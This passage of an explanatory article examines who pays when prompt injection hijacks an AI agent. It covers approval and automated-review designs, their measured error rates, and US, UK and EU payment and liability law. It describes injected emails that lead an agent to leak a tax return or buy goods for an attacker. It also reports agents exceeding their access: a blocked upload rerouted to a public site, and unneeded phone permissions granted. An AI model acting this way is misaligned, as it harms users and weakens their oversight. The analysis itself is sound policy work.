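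*Fixed restrictions* don't require judgment. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits or turns off features including live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connectors. ChatGPT can still browse saved copies of web pages, but no request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't use one to send data out. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and its announcement gives no measured reduction in attacks. The restrictions hold even if an attack completely misleads the model, but they remove most of what makes an agent useful. In the inbox example, the attack couldn't send the tax return out, but ChatGPT might not be able to read the new messages.

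*Approvals with limits* let the user answer once for a group of similar actions. ConLeash, the system presented in *Options, Not Clicks*, might offer to allow searches in one folder, or emails with certain attachments to certain recipients. Later actions within that limit run without a dialog, and the system asks the user again about anything outside it. In a study with 16 participants, earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls. Participants granted lasting permissions in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when they had an ordinary "Always Allow" button, but each ConLeash permission was narrower.

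The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved, while auto mode caught six. *Options, Not Clicks* acknowledges that this isn't a fair measure of auto mode's safety, because auto mode checks for dangerous actions and most of these were ordinary ones in a new place. However, one of the 291 deleted a folder in a different project.

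ConLeash has to classify each action with a language model before it applies its rules, and this classification took 4.69 seconds per call. Preparing the classifications in advance could remove most of that delay. Participants wrote 48 rules in plain language, and the system enforced 45. The other three failed because they were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos", though many people would phrase a rule that way.

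*Learned permissions* go further by predicting the user's decision. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share, and trained a system on their answers. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when only its high-confidence predictions were counted. For users with no earlier decisions to learn from, accuracy was 66.9%. The participants often granted too much or too little access, so even a system that predicted their decisions perfectly would sometimes repeat their mistakes.

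Sharma and colleagues tested this system on their banking and office tasks too. Without a history of past decisions, it allowed 25 of 609 attacks. Adding one reduced that to four, but the system then allowed every necessary action in only 64 of 92 tasks, down from 82. The researchers built the history from the benchmark's correct answers, so it was more consistent than any real user's would be.

Fewer, better-placed approvals keep the user involved while saving their attention for the actions that need it. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found that how well a model screens actions depends heavily on how clearly someone writes the rules. After Beno added examples and counterexamples, one model interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%, and caught 98.2% of risky ones, up from 89.3%. Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and the actions were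 synthetic. Someone also has to write the examples, which would be a lot to ask of a home user.

Letting the agent answer permission dialogs itself would save the user the most effort, but agents often grant more access than the task needs. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models as they operated Android phones. In the paper's main illustration, an agent setting an alarm lets the clock app use the microphone, which the alarm doesn't need. One comparison used dialogs that were identical except for the app that appeared to be making the request. The models granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the calendar app and in none when it appeared to come from a music player. Better instructions reduced unnecessary grants for some models, but sometimes made them refuse permissions the task needed.

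The paper suggests separating the agent that does the task from whatever authorizes its actions. Trębacz and colleagues defend Auto-review on similar grounds, arguing that an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

### Who decides and who answers

Anthropic's clause about users' responsibility for everything Claude does made more sense when they had to click "Allow". Automated review has moved many of those decisions to the company, but the clause is the same. In Cowork's automatic mode, the decisions are now divided as follows:

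| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which accounts and folders Claude can reach | The user |
| Which connector tools skip the review | The user, by choosing "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive |
| What the reviewer looks for and how cautious it is | Anthropic |
| Whether a reviewed action runs | Anthropic's reviewer, unless Claude asks the user after a block |

The second row leaves a large gap. If the owner of the inbox once clicked "Always allow" for sending email, the message containing the tax return may go out without the user or the reviewer checking it. Claude Code sets aside its users' broadest rules in auto mode because those rules would let commands skip the review. Cowork's users, who are less likely to know what such a rule allows, don't get the same protection for connector tools.

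There is a good case that automated review makes most people safer. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught many more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and it didn't get worse as sessions grew longer. Many programmers had been switching approval prompts off anyway. Automated review also stops the kind of leak that matters to consumers. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site, and auto mode blocked it. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in an interview that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode and that the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer".

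But few people want to be treated as the average reviewer when their own files are at risk. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It still advises users to approve actions manually for tasks that involve sensitive accounts or would be hard to undo. Much of what people want from an agent with access to their email falls into one of these categories. Of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study, 14 said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks.

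Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents also make their users worse at supervising them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. A user who sees a request only after repeated blocks has to judge a difficult action in the middle of a task they haven't been following. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add pauses at important moments and help users catch up on what the agent has been doing. Their position paper doesn't test whether this works, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

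Users also have few ways to check the reviewer. Claude Code lists the actions it recently blocked, usually with the name of the rule involved. But an action that the reviewer wrongly allows runs, and the user may not find out until it causes damage.

Businesses had more say in the change than consumers. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators time to review it and lets them turn auto mode off for everyone in their organization. In organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law, Claude Code still starts in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, but a person who keeps their own medical records in a connected folder gets the consumer default.

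Anthropic also chose which kinds of errors users would face. Early tests of auto mode showed that the quick first judgment alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. Adding a second, more careful judgment cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic knew these rates when it decided to use both judgments. The decision is reasonable for a product that would otherwise interrupt people constantly, but most of the users who are held responsible for the additional misses didn't know Anthropic was making it.

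## Who bears the loss in law

Who pays for an injected action depends on legislation as well as the company's terms. A clause that makes users responsible for everything their agent does applies only between them and the company. It doesn't change the bank's duty to refund a payment, which comes from legislation, and in the EU and UK users can still bring some claims against the company whatever the terms say. But users can still bear the loss, especially in the US, where payment law has long held people responsible when they give someone else access to their account.

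### US debit and credit cards

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, and it limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. Under the definition reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. An order that a hijacked agent sends to an attacker's address seems to fit this definition.

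However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An access device can be a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official interpretation from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applies this exception when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". Under this settled rule, someone who lends their son a debit card for groceries pays for the games console he buys with it.

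It isn't settled whether an AI agent is in the son's position. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think the law presumes a transfer authorized once the consumer has given an agent payment credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, points out that Regulation E leaves open whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds, and it found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. According to the website State of AI, no court had ruled on the exception either.

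Users have a reasonable counterargument. Under another CFPB comment, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. In a prompt injection, the attacker chooses the purchase, and the user gives the attacker nothing. But the attacker deceives the agent into using the card or login without ever obtaining either, and the comment doesn't clearly cover that. The outcome may depend on whether a court thinks the agent or the attacker "initiated" the transfer.

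If the transfer does count as unauthorized, the bank's contract can't make the consumer liable for more than Regulation E allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Carelessness doesn't increase the consumer's liability either. The official commentary gives the example of someone who writes a PIN on the card.

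Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, a card payment is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when someone's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that another person acts for them. A shop that receives an order from a customer's signed-in account has good reason to believe that the order comes from someone acting for the customer, so the payment is arguably authorized even if an agent exceeded its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but a shop that shipped to the address in the order has delivered as agreed.

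Banks are unsure of their position too. The Consumer Bankers Association describes existing protections as having "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E can make them liable for "errors," which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones.

### Authentication and consent in the UK and EU

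British and European payment rules distinguish *authentication* from *consent*. Authentication checks that a card or login is genuine, for example by sending a code to the customer's phone. Consent is the customer's agreement to the payment. An agent using a saved card can pass authentication for a payment the customer has not agreed to.

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a UK bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorize, and authorization depends on consent. The customer can consent to one payment or to a series, in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that it was authenticated and accurately recorded. Even then, under regulation 75, a record that the customer's card or login was used, such as a log showing that the correct account placed the order, isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

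Customers can lose this protection through *gross negligence*. The recitals (the explanatory opening) of the EU's current payment directive describe this as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a password in plain view beside the card. A bank could argue that connecting an agent to a financial account against the company's express advice was grossly negligent. The argument would be much weaker against a person who merely clicked "Allow", because over 86% of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, and it is hard to call something exceptional carelessness when most people do it.

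For online shopping in the UK, gross negligence usually doesn't matter. Under regulation 77, a customer who hasn't acted fraudulently bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment made in connection with a distance contract, which includes most online orders. There are exceptions, such as gambling and financial services. A UK user whose agent buys something online therefore mainly has to establish that they didn't consent. The EU directive has no such rule for distance contracts. According to Zammit and Savona, payment providers in the EU generally bear unauthorized losses unless the customer was grossly negligent.

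The EU is replacing these rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted the new texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, but they don't apply yet. According to the law firm Freshfields, the new texts keep the duty to refund unauthorized payments and add a refund for consumers whom a fraudster tricks into paying by impersonating their bank. A typical prompt injection wouldn't qualify for the new refund, because it deceives software rather than the consumer and needn't impersonate the bank.

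### One purchase, three kinds of approval

Suppose a stranger's email makes the inbox agent order a $400 pair of headphones from the user's shopping account, which has a card saved in it. The headphones go to the attacker. The shop is honest and charges its normal price. The table gives the likely position in each of three cases, though no court has confirmed it:

| What allowed the purchase | US debit card | UK or EU card |
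|---|---|---|
| The user confirmed it | The user probably pays | The user probably pays, unless the dialog misstated the payment |
| A standing permission covered it | The user probably pays, if the agent counts as someone given access | Open: the bank must show that the permission amounted to consent |
| Automated action review allowed it | Much the same as with a standing permission | Open, but the user's strongest case |

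Asking users to confirm a payment gives them only weak protection against an injected action, and their confirmation is quite strong evidence against them afterwards. A person who clicked "Allow" on an order for $400 of headphones has agreed to pay that shop that amount. They could object that the dialog didn't show the attacker's address, but they consented to the payment, which the dialog may have described accurately. If it had shown $40 or a different shop, they could say they never agreed to this transaction.

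*A standing permission covered it.* In the US, the user's problem is that they gave the agent access, and an "Always allow" rule makes that harder to deny. A UK bank could say that the rule was consent to a series of payments. The user could answer that they had agreed to purchases they asked for, not to any purchase a stranger might suggest, and that they gave this permission to an AI company in its app, not in a form agreed with the bank. Much would depend on the bank's terms, which might treat any use of a saved card as consent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes this as an authorized agent producing an unauthorized outcome, and argues that the payments industry needs a better answer about what counts as consent.

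*Automated review allowed it.* The user hasn't agreed to this payment and may not have agreed to any class of payments. A UK or EU bank would have to argue that by leaving the reviewer switched on, the user let the AI company consent for them. That argument seems weak, particularly if the reviewer was on by default. Regulation E helps the user less, because the exception depends on who had access to the account, not on who approved the transfer. The user has a better complaint against the AI company in this case, since its own software made the decision.

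A small change to the attack could affect who bears the loss as much as the type of approval does. If a dishonest seller plants instructions that make agents buy the seller's own overpriced headphones, the user receives a pair. A US bank could then argue that the payment was not an unauthorized transfer, because the definition excludes transfers that benefit the consumer.

### When the agent is a defective product

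If the bank won't refund the money, the user may seek compensation from the company that made the agent. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems used through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from December 9. The 1985 directive still governs agents placed on the market earlier, but a substantial modification, which can come through a software update, may bring such an agent under the new rules.

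A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular user expected. Several of the factors that courts must consider bear directly on agents:

- The assessment includes the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect. An AI company therefore can't defend its agent simply by showing that it was safe by itself.
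- Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, though the way a company presents its product does count.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Approval fatigue is a similar lapse, and the companies themselves describe it as common.
- If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. A user could apply this to automated action review.

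An agent open to prompt injection is not necessarily defective. A company could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect complete resistance, because nobody knows how to build an agent that has it, and the directive doesn't treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists. The company would have more trouble using the defense for defects that the state of scientific knowledge made impossible to discover, because the industry already knows about prompt injection.

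The bigger obstacle is the kind of loss. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover pure economic loss or breaches of privacy:

| What the injected action does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Permanently deletes a year of family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
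| Deletes photographs that the user can restore free from a backup | Probably nothing to compensate |
| Deletes files that the user also needed for work | No |
| Forwards a tax return to a stranger | No, although data protection law may give a claim |
| Orders $400 of headphones for the attacker | Almost certainly not, since the loss is purely financial |

So the directive is most useful for the kind of damage that agents have already done by accident, such as wiping a folder. It does little about the theft of money or information, which is more likely to be an attacker's goal.

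Where it does apply, it protects users well. Article 15 prevents a company from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so a clause about "all actions" can't remove it. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the company's liability, but the user's own fault can. A court might have to decide whether a careless click was negligence or a lapse the manufacturer should have foreseen. Users must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that the defect or link is likely. These evidence rules matter a great deal for agents because the company holds many of the records of what happened.

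The directive also affects who is liable for a faulty connector. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it supplies the component or authorizes its integration, but under the recitals, making the connection technically possible is not enough. An AI company would therefore probably be liable for a connector that it presents as part of its product, but not for a faulty custom server whose address the user pasted in. The user could claim against that server's developer, unless the server was free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. When neither server is faulty, as in the Snyk Labs combination, a claim would have to rest on a defect in the agent itself.

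### Unfair terms and reasonable care

EU and UK law also limits what companies can put in consumer contracts. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term that the consumer couldn't negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The British act applies the same test to notices, which helps when it's unclear whether a clause on a help page is part of the contract.

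A user could argue that Anthropic's clause is unbalanced because Anthropic designs the model and the reviewer and sets their error rates, but makes the user responsible for both. Anthropic could reply that users choose the connectors, that it warns them plainly, and that somebody has to be responsible to the shop when an agent places an order. "You remain responsible" might also mean only that users are responsible to third parties for what Claude does, and that they keep any claims against Anthropic. Where a consumer term has more than one meaning, both laws favor the consumer's reading.

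A user who defeated the clause would still need a legal claim to get compensation. For lost money in the UK, the most promising claim is probably that the company breached its duty to provide the service with reasonable care and skill, a duty that a trader can't exclude. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly and fixed known weaknesses would have a good defense even if an attack succeeded. US law has no general equivalent of the European unfairness test. US courts can refuse to enforce "unconscionable" terms, but unconscionability is usually harder to prove than unfairness.

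### What regulators and payment companies have done

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026) adds that this holds even if another company designed the agent, and that businesses that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance covers agents that businesses use with their customers, such as one that processes refunds. It doesn't settle who pays when a customer's own agent goes wrong. A companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (CMA, 2026), warns that people who delegate tasks may defer too readily to the agent and become less able to step in, and that opaque decisions can make it harder to seek redress.

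Financial regulators are still asking questions. Payment Expert (2026) reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority would consider whether agent payments need new regulation. In July, the UK government acknowledged that its payment regulations predate AI, and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects to see a need for new consent rules, because the existing authentication requirements were written on the assumption that a person starts each payment.

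At least one payment company has moved ahead of the law. State of AI reports that American Express launched Agent Purchase Protection in 2026. A voluntary offer like this can help cardholders, but the company sets the conditions, and people who pay in other ways gain nothing.

### Should users pay?

The case for user liability is stronger than the evidence that people are poor supervisors may suggest. The user chose the agent, benefits from it and can disconnect it, while the shop and the bank saw only a normal order from the right account. The common law has dealt with similar problems for centuries by holding people to what their representatives appear to have authority to do. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* describes a white paper in which Meta and an industry coalition apply these common-law principles to AI agents, partly hoping to pre-empt "rigid" regulation. Full refunds would also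 invite abuse, since anyone who regretted a purchase could blame a prompt injection, and a bank would struggle to disprove the claim.

But the rule about family members and co-workers makes sense because people can judge whom to trust with a card and can ask for the money back. Users can't judge an agent in the same way, and they can't recover money from the software or, usually, from an anonymous attacker. The company that makes the agent is better placed to prevent attacks, and it can spread the remaining losses over all its customers. If users bear those losses, the company has less financial reason to improve its defenses. Concerns about abuse are a better reason to investigate claims, as banks already do with disputed card payments, than to refuse them all.

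The law can divide a loss between parties. UK customers may have to pay up to £35 when someone misuses their lost or stolen card, which gives them a reason to be careful while limiting their loss. For certain bank transfers that fraudsters trick people into making, UK rules split the reimbursement equally between the sending and receiving payment providers, up to £85,000. Freshfields (2026) considers what would happen if regulators extended this approach to agents, and warns that payment providers' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorize payments so quickly. It suggests that providers negotiate contracts to share the risk with agent developers. Under such a contract, the bank could refund the user and recover part of the money from the company whose agent followed the attacker's instructions.
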